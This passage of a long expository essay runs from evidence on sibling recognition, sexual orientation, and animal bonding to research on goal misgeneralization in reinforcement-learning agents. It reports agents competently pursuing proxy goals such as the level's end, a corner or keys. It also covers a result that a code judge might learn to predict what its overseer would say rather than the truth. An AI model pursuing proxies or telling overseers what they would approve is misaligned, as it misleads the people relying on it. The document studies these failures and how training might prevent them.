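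Among people without the maternal cue, a correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in generosity. Personality, quarrels and other events between siblings could explain much of the rest. These cues are better at predicting whom a person will treat as a sibling than how warmly the person will treat them.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The findings on generosity have held up well. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, ran six studies in California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. Where the maternal cue was absent, years of living together correlated with generosity at 0.35 to 0.63 in five of the samples. In Argentina the correlation was 0.19 and could have been due to chance. Where the cue was present, generosity did not detectably rise with years together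 in any of the six samples.

Sznycer and colleagues found no sign that seeing one's *father* care for a baby had the same effect. However, degree of relatedness predicted generosity separately from the two cues, so people may take some account of what they know about their families or use further cues, such as resemblance. The similarity between countries fits an innate rule, but all six samples came from societies where mothers usually care for their own babies. A society where they did not would be a better test.

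Evidence on sexual aversion is more mixed. Sznycer and colleagues cite an experiment in which De Smet and others recorded Belgian women's facial muscle activity as they imagined sexual acts with a brother. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed a stronger disgust response, which is harder to fake in facial muscles than on a questionnaire.

Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, asked Chinese students to react to a story about a brother and sister who became lovers. The analysis included 322 students with exactly one sibling, of the opposite sex. Among the 75 men without the maternal cue, those within about three years of their sister's age scored 9.9 for aversion, compared with 7.2 for the others. The difference remained after Luo controlled for how many years the siblings had lived together, which suggests that the first few years of life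 may matter most. Women showed no such difference. Luo had predicted this, reasoning that women are so sensitive to growing up with a brother that a small age gap adds nothing, but the result would be the same if the rule didn't operate in women at all.

Two other studies found less support. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgments, while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. This reverses the pattern Lieberman and colleagues found, though the sample was small. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* asked about 1,800 people what had actually happened in their families. Those who grew up in closer proximity to a sibling were less likely to report incest, but this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors.

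One of those factors was disgust at sibling incest. If living together prevents incest by making people disgusted by it, controlling for disgust will hide that effect. This doesn't explain the result for the maternal cue, which showed no clear link with incest even before any controls. Sexual abuse by a parent was a much stronger predictor than any cue to kinship. It seems reasonable to conclude that a rule for recognising siblings exists and affects generosity, and that it probably contributes to sexual aversion, but that neither cue has an all-or-nothing effect.

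The maternal cue may also help explain the kibbutz results. A child visiting her parents in the afternoon presumably had some chance to see her mother with a new baby, but she never saw her mother care for her classmates. If the cue matters, older kibbutz siblings should have been more averse to incest than younger ones, whereas birth order shouldn't matter if the taboo explains everything. None of the kibbutz studies made this comparison.

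### Genetic males raised as girls

Upbringing can affect whether someone in the household seems like a sibling, but it appears to have much less influence on which sex a man finds attractive. The strongest evidence comes from a practice that doctors have since largely abandoned. Between 1960 and 2000, many American doctors believed that a boy who was born with a malformed penis or lost his penis in an accident would be happier as a girl. Surgeons operated on some of these infants, and their parents raised them as girls.

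Bailey, Vasey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, found seven published cases of boys reassigned as girls that reported the person's later sexual orientation. Two had lost their penises in surgical accidents and were reassigned, socially and surgically, at 7 and 17 months. The other five had cloacal exstrophy, a severe malformation of the abdomen, and were reassigned at birth. Neither the accidents nor cloacal exstrophy disturbs the male hormones that act on the brain before birth. The five people whose ages at follow-up are known were between 11 and 32.

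All seven were attracted to females, one of them "predominantly". If upbringing determined sexual orientation, nearly all of them should have been attracted to males. In most Western surveys, fewer than 5 per cent of people are mainly attracted to their own sex. If people raised as girls had only a 5 per cent chance of being attracted to women, the probability that all seven would be is 0.05⁷, less than one in a billion.

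But seven cases are too few to show that upbringing has no influence. If only 65 per cent of such people were attracted to females, seven out of seven would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. The cases may also be unrepresentative. Six of the seven were living as males by the time of the follow-up, while several other people with cloacal exstrophy who were still living as females declined to discuss whom they were attracted to. Bailey and colleagues suspect that these people were attracted to women too, but if three of them were attracted to men, the count would be seven out of ten.

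The parents also knew that their child had been born male and might have treated the child differently from other girls. Bailey and colleagues doubt that subtle signals could outweigh surgery and years of being raised as a girl. A related report, *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004), draws on studies of 29 children with cloacal exstrophy. All the children assigned female shifted markedly toward typically male development, even without the usual surges of male hormones after birth and at puberty. Together, this is strong evidence that something before birth largely determines whether most males will be attracted to females. We can't conclude anything about women from it, because there have been no comparable cases of girls raised as boys.

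Sexual orientation can resist upbringing without being highly heritable. In the better-sampled twin studies, when one identical twin was non-heterosexual, the other was too in about 24 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for fraternal twins. Bailey and colleagues calculate a heritability of about 0.32 from these figures, lower than the pooled estimate for political attitudes. Identical twins can also differ because of events in the womb or chance in brain development, and both fall under non-shared environment in the model. Among identical twins with different orientations, the non-heterosexual twin typically recalled behaving less like other children of the same sex, so whatever made the twins differ probably acted by childhood.

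An innate attraction to females comes close to having a fixed target, but the target is a very broad category. It doesn't determine which woman a man falls in love with, and his rule for recognising siblings, if he has one, excludes a few women who lived in his childhood home. The reassignment cases also don't show whether the fixed element is a reward, such as pleasure at certain voices or shapes, or an inductive bias.

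### Sheep raised by goats

Sheep and goat mothers, like human mothers, form close bonds with their own young. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998) describes how the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick of the Babraham Institute in Cambridge had goats foster 21 newborn lambs and sheep foster 18 newborn kids.

As adults, the fostered males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mothers' species. They kept this preference even after living only with their own species. *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), the original report, concludes that a mother's bond with her son may irreversibly determine his social and sexual preferences. Mothers' influence on daughters was weaker and completely reversible.

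The experiment showed that males learn which species to prefer sexually from their upbringing, rather than having the species built in. Nearly every male sheep prefers sheep because nearly every sheep has a sheep for a mother. To predict a male's preference, one needs to know only the species of the animal that raised him. A female's preference also depends on her upbringing, but later company can undo the effect, so one would also need to know which animals she has lived with recently.

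The fostered males still preferred females, so the sheep experiments don't show that sexual preference is entirely learned. Nor do the human cases show that it is entirely fixed, since they changed whether parents raised the child as a boy or a girl, while the experiments with sheep and goats changed the species of the parent. Perhaps males of many species inherit an attraction to females and learn from their mothers what a female of their own species looks like.

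The follow-up study, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), compared other kinds of behaviour in animals that had grown up in mixed groups of sheep and goats. Fostered animals of both sexes played and groomed like their foster mothers' species, but their aggression, browsing, climbing and calls were typical of their genetic species. The mother's influence on play and grooming is more striking because every animal had both species to imitate.

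### Changing the circuit in voles

These studies all changed the surroundings of animals or people whose innate mechanisms were presumably normal. Experiments on voles, which are small rodents, change the innate mechanisms instead. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while their close relatives, meadow voles, are solitary and mate with many partners. Male prairie voles have more receptors for the hormone vasopressin than male meadow voles do in the ventral forebrain, a region involved in reward, but the two species have broadly similar dopamine receptors there.

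In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the gene for the vasopressin receptor into the ventral forebrain of male meadow voles. They let each male live with a female and later gave him a choice between her and a stranger. Males with the extra receptors were much more likely than ordinary meadow voles to prefer the familiar female. Both groups had the same surroundings, so the change in the brain must have caused the difference. Lim and her colleagues think the new receptors worked by connecting with reward circuits that meadow voles already had.

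Someone who knew only about the extra receptors could have predicted that a male would prefer a familiar partner, but not which female that would be. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides this by choosing which female to put in his cage. The innate mechanism supplies a rule, roughly "become attached to the one you have lived and mated with", and the change to the circuit determines how strongly the rule operates. Prairie voles also share a nest and raise young with their mates. One gene was enough to shift a male meadow vole's preference in a laboratory test, but nobody has shown that it would make him help raise his young.

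A later experiment makes it harder to predict attachments from a list of the brain's parts. Many studies with drugs had suggested that prairie voles need the receptor for another hormone, oxytocin, to bond. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles that lacked a working oxytocin receptor. Males and females still preferred their mates to strangers. Mothers still gave birth to live pups, and parents cared for them until they were weaned.

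The drugs may have affected other receptors too, or voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way to bond. In the second case, an adult that suddenly lost the receptor might fail to bond, even though voles born without it do bond. Either way, voles without the receptor still bonded, though most researchers had thought it essential. Two voles with noticeably different circuitry could therefore become attached in much the same way to whichever animal shared their nest.

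## Agents trained on one reward in different environments

In the vole experiments, researchers changed a brain circuit and kept the surroundings the same. With artificial agents, researchers can instead train many agents of the same design on one reward function and change only the levels the agents practise on. If the reward function alone determined an agent's final values, all of these agents would end up pursuing the same thing.

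### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments showing that a trained agent can competently pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. One experiment used CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. Each agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

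When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were far more likely to go for it in the test, and larger shares made this more likely still. The reward function was the same throughout. Someone who knew only that function would have wrongly predicted that the agents that had always found the coin at the end would go for it in the test.

Those agents weren't completely indifferent to coins. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end hit the visible coin more often than that.

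The two parts of the CoinRun agent had also learned different wrong goals. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* makes value estimates that help train the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic seems to have learned to value being at the wall and the actor to move right, although only the coin had ever earned reward.

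The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. The term applies only if the agent remains capable. An agent that froze or wandered about in unfamiliar levels would also earn little, but we could learn nothing about its goals from its behaviour. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The probability that the agent had a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

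Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly designed reward. An agent that finds a loophole in its reward function scores highly by doing something its designers didn't want, whereas the CoinRun agents scored badly on the same reward function used to train them.

### Corners, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in a maze where the agent, drawn as a mouse, earned reward for reaching cheese. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers. In any region larger than one square,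 a mouse that goes to the exact corner sometimes misses the cheese, so the reward already favoured going to the cheese over going to the corner.

A single trained network can also pursue both goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that steered a mouse to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Shard theory predicts this kind of mixture, in which different situations bring out different values. But a mouse that had only one goal and noticed cheese better at close range might behave in much the same way.

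In another of Langosco's environments, agents came to treat a means of getting reward somewhat like an end. They earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents did well by collecting every key. In test levels the ratio was reversed, and agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn such goals because they encounter chances to pursue them more often than they receive the reward.

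Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, changed only how long each round of a game lasted. Their agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. Monsters are almost always present in a 25-step round, but longer rounds often continue after the last monster is gone.

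All the agents then played rounds of 200 steps. The agent that had trained on 25-step rounds kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than an agent that had trained on 200-step rounds. An agent that had trained on 100-step rounds behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one. Even the short rounds contained enough information to tell the goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields did well in short rounds, so training did little to change that preference.

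Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from one round to the next. During training, an expert visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own rewards and would have done better by standing still. The reward function gave no points for following anyone, so a forecast based on it would have missed what the agent had learned to do.

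### How many levels must tell the goals apart?

A few randomly placed coins corrected the CoinRun agents, but slightly enlarging the region where the cheese could appear didn't correct the mice. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theory of when such corrections work. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal also earns the maximum reward. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. In a *distinguishing* level, at least one perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal falls short of the maximum reward by more than some amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, since a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

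Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share when the agent is put to use. The total reward in each level, called the *return*, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training adjusts the agent to maximize its average return over the training levels, but always stops some amount ε short of the maximum.

The researchers prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, where its average return falls short of the best possible by more than βC. Suppose α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns the full return in 99 per cent of the training mazes. Even if it earns nothing in the other 1 per cent, its average return is at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 below the best possible, which is within the tolerated 0.02, so training can stop with this mouse. If 90 per cent of later mazes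 are distinguishing (β = 0.9) and C = 0.5, its average return there falls short by more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The theorem shows only that such a mouse is possible. A mouse that goes to the cheese also passes training, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two training will produce.

Once α exceeds ε, the reward starts to limit how badly the mouse can do, though only gradually. If its average shortfall in distinguishing training levels is s, then its overall shortfall is at least αs. This must be no more than ε, so s can be at most ε/α. With ε = 0.02, the limits are:

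| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Largest average shortfall in those levels |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 (the agent could earn nothing there) |
| 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 |

At α = 0.10, a mouse could still ignore the cheese completely in a fifth of the distinguishing mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested ordinary training, which samples levels at random, in three environments. One was a maze with the cheese usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and tried 0 and 1.

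In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents pursued the proxy goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. With the dish, about 1 per cent was enough to stop this. Below these thresholds, agents still did well in the usual levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish in the distinguishing ones, so they hadn't simply lost their abilities. CoinRun agents improved greatly at 2 per cent. No single safe share seems to apply to every environment.

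Longer training should help, because it makes ε smaller. With the dish and α = 0.001, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained for more than the usual 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, extending training to as many as 1.5 billion steps helped less and less.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, suggest why agents might learn the proxy goal first. They trained simulated mice in an empty grid where the cheese was in the top left corner about a third of the time and in a random place otherwise. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to go to the top left corner by a route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. The reward function was the same at every stage, so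 what the mouse pursued depended on when training stopped.

Their theory describes an idealized learner that prefers whichever policy has the lower value of

nG + λ log n

where n is the number of attempts it has learned from, G is the policy's average shortfall and λ measures the policy's complexity. A simple policy with a larger shortfall can win while n is small. The learner switches to the more complex policy when

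n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

If the simple policy falls short only in distinguishing levels, the difference in G is α times its shortfall there. For example, if the difference in λ is 20 and the shortfall is 0.5, the learner switches after about 3,200 attempts when α = 0.1 and about 43,000 when α = 0.01. If the distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the learner therefore needs about thirteen times as much experience. Elliott and colleagues haven't proved that real training follows this rule, but in their experiments the measured complexity rose sharply whenever the shortfall dropped, as they had predicted.

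### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A training method could look for distinguishing levels instead of waiting for them to turn up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. If the mouse ignored the cheese, an adversary that always picked the levels where the agent's regret is highest would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse went for it. *Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible.

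The researchers' second theorem is that any policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible average return, on every mixture of levels in the level space. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent can see the whole level, so there is a policy that does the best possible thing in each one. Its regret is 0 everywhere, which means the lowest achievable maximum is 0.
2. A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level.
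3. The average regret over any mixture of levels can't be higher than the highest regret in a single level, so the policy's average shortfall is at most ε.

With ε = 0.02, the mouse that could lose more than 0.45 after ordinary training can now lose at most 0.02, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in the original training set. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every mixture is within ε of the minimax-regret ideal. The guarantee applies only to the agent's return, so a mouse could still slightly prefer corners, as long as this never lowered its return by more than 0.02.

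The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever the mouse does, the adversary can place the cheese so that the mouse has some regret. Training then doesn't push regret in other levels below this unavoidable amount, so a wrong goal could survive in them.

Practical methods only approximate the adversary. One of the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. This method can repeat a distinguishing level only after random sampling has produced one. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, the researchers chose edits that could move walls but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make new distinguishing levels only by editing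 existing ones. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese, agents learned the intended goal even with α = 0.

All of the regret-based methods beat random sampling in the corner maze. They produced cheese-seeking mice when 1 per cent of the sampled levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10 per cent. Some trained mice still failed to go to the cheese in certain places. The researchers also tried keeping the cheese within a small region around the corner in the distinguishing levels. Mice trained on these levels with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere, while those trained with random sampling did badly whatever the size of the region.

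Regret is also hard to estimate, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. The practical estimate is the best return the agent has achieved in that level minus its current average return. If the best possible return is 0.9 and the agent has always got 0.1, its true regret is 0.8 but the estimate is 0. The method then discards a level that the agent needs to train on. In keys and chests, where agents rarely happened to get a good result in levels with few chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

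The researchers could compute regret exactly by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal at every α above zero they tried. However, this method requires solving every level in advance, which is realistic for small mazes but not for most tasks people would want an agent to do.

Choosing the levels where the agent gets the least reward would avoid the need for these estimates, but it works badly. In many mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy gets no reward. An adversary that selects levels with low returns therefore selects these impossible mazes. In the corner environment, they made up about 80 per cent of its stored levels for most values of α, compared with about 18 per cent of the usual levels before selection. The agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

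### When reward is enough

These results suggest when training on a correct reward would be enough to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal. Pursuing any rival goal that matters must earn less reward than pursuing the intended one in some level. Training has to include such levels often enough that an agent ignoring them would lose more reward than the tolerated shortfall, and the reward has to be correct in them. The agent also has to explore enough to find what earns reward there. The situations it meets later must fall within the range of levels that training covered. For a language model, even an unfamiliar prompt could fall outside that range.

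Most of these conditions concern the environment and the training method, so nobody can check them by reading the reward function. They also fail in ordinary life. A child in the town that praises candour may never meet a situation that distinguishes candour from approval, because the two always go together there.

Sometimes designers can't supply the missing training examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers only when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer can't label that code correctly. Adding more examples that the engineer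 can label correctly would not help.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside the training situations, even if all the feedback was correct. The result assumes that two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, and that the training method might produce *any* agent that performs perfectly in those situations. Abdel Sadek's first theorem allows some levels that distinguish the goals but depends on imperfect training, whereas this result applies to perfect training with no such levels. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and the second assumption is strong, because real training methods favour some agents over others.

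Continued learning can correct a wrong goal if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all of them and earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and had no further reward to learn from.

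### Inductive bias and chance

When the reward fits two goals equally well, something else determines which one the agent learns. In another of Langosco's mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Colour and shape always went together in training, so the reward gave no reason to prefer either. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seems to have an inductive bias towards colour.

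Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still strongly preferred the gem. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

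The explanation probably lies in how the agents receive images. Each image is split into three layers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green layers. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from either layer. An agent that happens to rely on the green layer will go for a green line, while one that relies on the red layer will barely detect that line and will go for the gem. When the choice was between a red line and a green one on a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly. How strongly each agent preferred the green line explained 56 per cent of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent general preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of layer.

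Brown and Young propose that an agent's goals depend on a few hidden variables that change predictably during training, so its training history may matter too. An inductive bias can also depend on details that have little to do with the task. In the dish experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the mice six identical input layers marking the dish and only one marking the cheese, to make them more likely to adopt the dish as a goal. With one layer for each, even random sampling produced cheese-seeking mice fairly reliably when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. The reward and the mazes were the same in both cases, so the threshold of about 1 per cent partly reflects how the dish was represented in the mice's input.

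Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting connections and which mazes it trains on. The seed's effect therefore combines chance differences in the learner's starting state with small differences in its environment. In their largest comparison, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three layers. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It had the same reward function, design and general kind of training as the other 511, so nobody could have used these to pick it out in advance.

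## Predicting preferences from a whole training history

A record of how agents trained might be enough to predict what most of them will prefer, even if nobody can foresee every unusual agent. Brown and Young tested this on agents that learned to find objects in mazes.

Each maze was a grid of 8 by 8 squares, about a fifth of them walls. In each *stage* of training, an agent earned reward for reaching a goal object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross, which appeared in a new place in every maze. Training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents had only one stage, and others had a second with a different goal. This gave 108 agents. Brown and Young also trained agents in mazes with a *distractor*, a second object that earned nothing, which brought the total to 298.

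They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached one, the other or neither. These tests added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent had trained on. The four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

The reward function is little help in predicting most of these choices. An agent that earned reward only for red crosses will presumably pick a red cross over anything else, but only 23 of the 276 pairs include one. In the other 253, such as a blue cross against a red diamond, neither object ever earned the agent any reward.

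### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess players use for their ratings. If two objects have scores V₁ and V₂ and the agent goes to one of them, the probability that it goes to the first is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V₁ − V₂)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means a probability of 76 per cent. Scores like these don't fit every possible agent. One that preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses would have no consistent ranking to score.

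The real agents were mostly consistent. Brown and Young calculated scores from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct 89.73 per cent of the time. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda that grew out of the experiments, describes this as compressing 276 choice probabilities into 24 scores.

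Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of other colours to other red things. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds, for which colour mattered much more than shape. Black had the least influence of any colour. The maze walls were also black, so looking for black would have been a poor way to find a goal.

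Langosco's maze agent had the opposite bias. Both experiments used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so the difference probably comes from the images. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each appear in only one colour layer, unlike Langosco's yellow. Their objects were also 16 pixels wide, unlike Langosco's thin lines. Neither experiment shows that artificial agents in general favour shape or colour.

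Values from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward since the first stage. To check that this was typical, Brown and Young compared pairs of training histories that differed in only one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even when it was missing from their second. Parents' influence on political attitudes can similarly last into their children's thirties, though perhaps for different reasons.

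Existing values could also block new ones. Suppose an agent first trains on a red object that isn't a cross, and then on red crosses. It ends up valuing red more than before, but it values crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses does. This is probably because going to red things already earns reward in the second stage, so there is little pressure to learn about crosses. The training records fit this explanation. Agents usually did worse for a while when their goal changed, but some didn't, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

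Blocking makes the order of the stages matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came in the second goal instead of the first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing the stages made no strong difference.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from the training history alone, without testing the trained agent. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million adjustable weights in each agent's network with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

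Write w for the list of hidden numbers and φ for an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table, the *saliency matrix*, that controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent goes to it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

The simulation then improves w in small steps, as real training improves a network. It increases p, but also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. With τ as the size of that bonus, each step changes w in proportion to

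(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so the goal's value stops rising there. Call this target T. If w₀ was the list of hidden numbers before the stage began, then afterwards it is

w = w₀ + [(T − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target and the goal's current value. Many settings of w would close this gap, and the formula picks the one nearest to w₀, a move called a *projection*. Old values persist in the model because training changes w only as much as needed to make the new goal attractive enough.

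Suppose every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1, and learning about one feature doesn't affect any other. All values start at zero and T is 5. If an agent trains on red crosses, Sᵀφ is 2 for cross and 1 for red, and its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The hidden numbers become (5/5) × 2 = 2 for cross and (5/5) × 1 = 1 for red. Multiplying again by salience gives a value of 4 for cross and 1 for red. A blue cross, which shares only its shape with the goal, scores 4, and a red diamond, which shares only its colour, scores 1. If offered both, the simulated agent would go to the blue cross 94 per cent of the time, to the red diamond 5 per cent, and to neither 2 per cent (rounded).

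In a second stage, the gap starts from whatever value the new goal already has, and four-fifths of the increase again goes to the shape. The results for several training histories are:

| Training history | Cross | Diamond | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
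| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that trains on blue diamonds before red crosses keeps its liking for both blue and diamonds. One that trains on red diamonds first comes to like red more and crosses less than if it had trained only on red crosses. If an agent already likes crosses, it values a red cross at 4 when the second stage begins. This is only 1 below the reward, and red gains a fifth of that gap, or 0.2. If the agent trains on red crosses first, red gains 1.

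Psychologists have a very similar equation for animals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* sets out, the change in how strongly an animal associates a cue with reward is

ΔV = β(λ − ΣV)

Here β is a learning rate, λ is the strength of association that the reward supports, and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present. As in the dopamine experiments with rats, an animal learns nothing about a second cue once the first makes ΣV equal to λ. The target T plays the same role as λ. Psychologists disagree about how reliably blocking occurs in animals. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) defends the effect against 15 failed replications by Maes and colleagues, and attributes those failures partly to the methods used. The blocking in the mazes doesn't depend on how reliably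 it occurs in animals.

In Brown and Young's fitted model, unlike in the worked example, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. In the fitted table, for instance, training on diamonds makes agents value circles somewhat more. Crosses also have about twice the effective learning rate of red, and diamonds have a lower rate than red, which matches the results for agents trained on red crosses and red diamonds. The fitted τ was 0.698, so T is about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent goes to a lone goal 81 per cent of the time.

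### Does the history improve the forecast?

Brown and Young tested how much the history matters by comparing their model with two others, one given the stages without their order and one given only the last stage. They measured each model's *loss*, how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. Perfect predictions would have a loss of 0.

| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
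|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Ignores earlier stages | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

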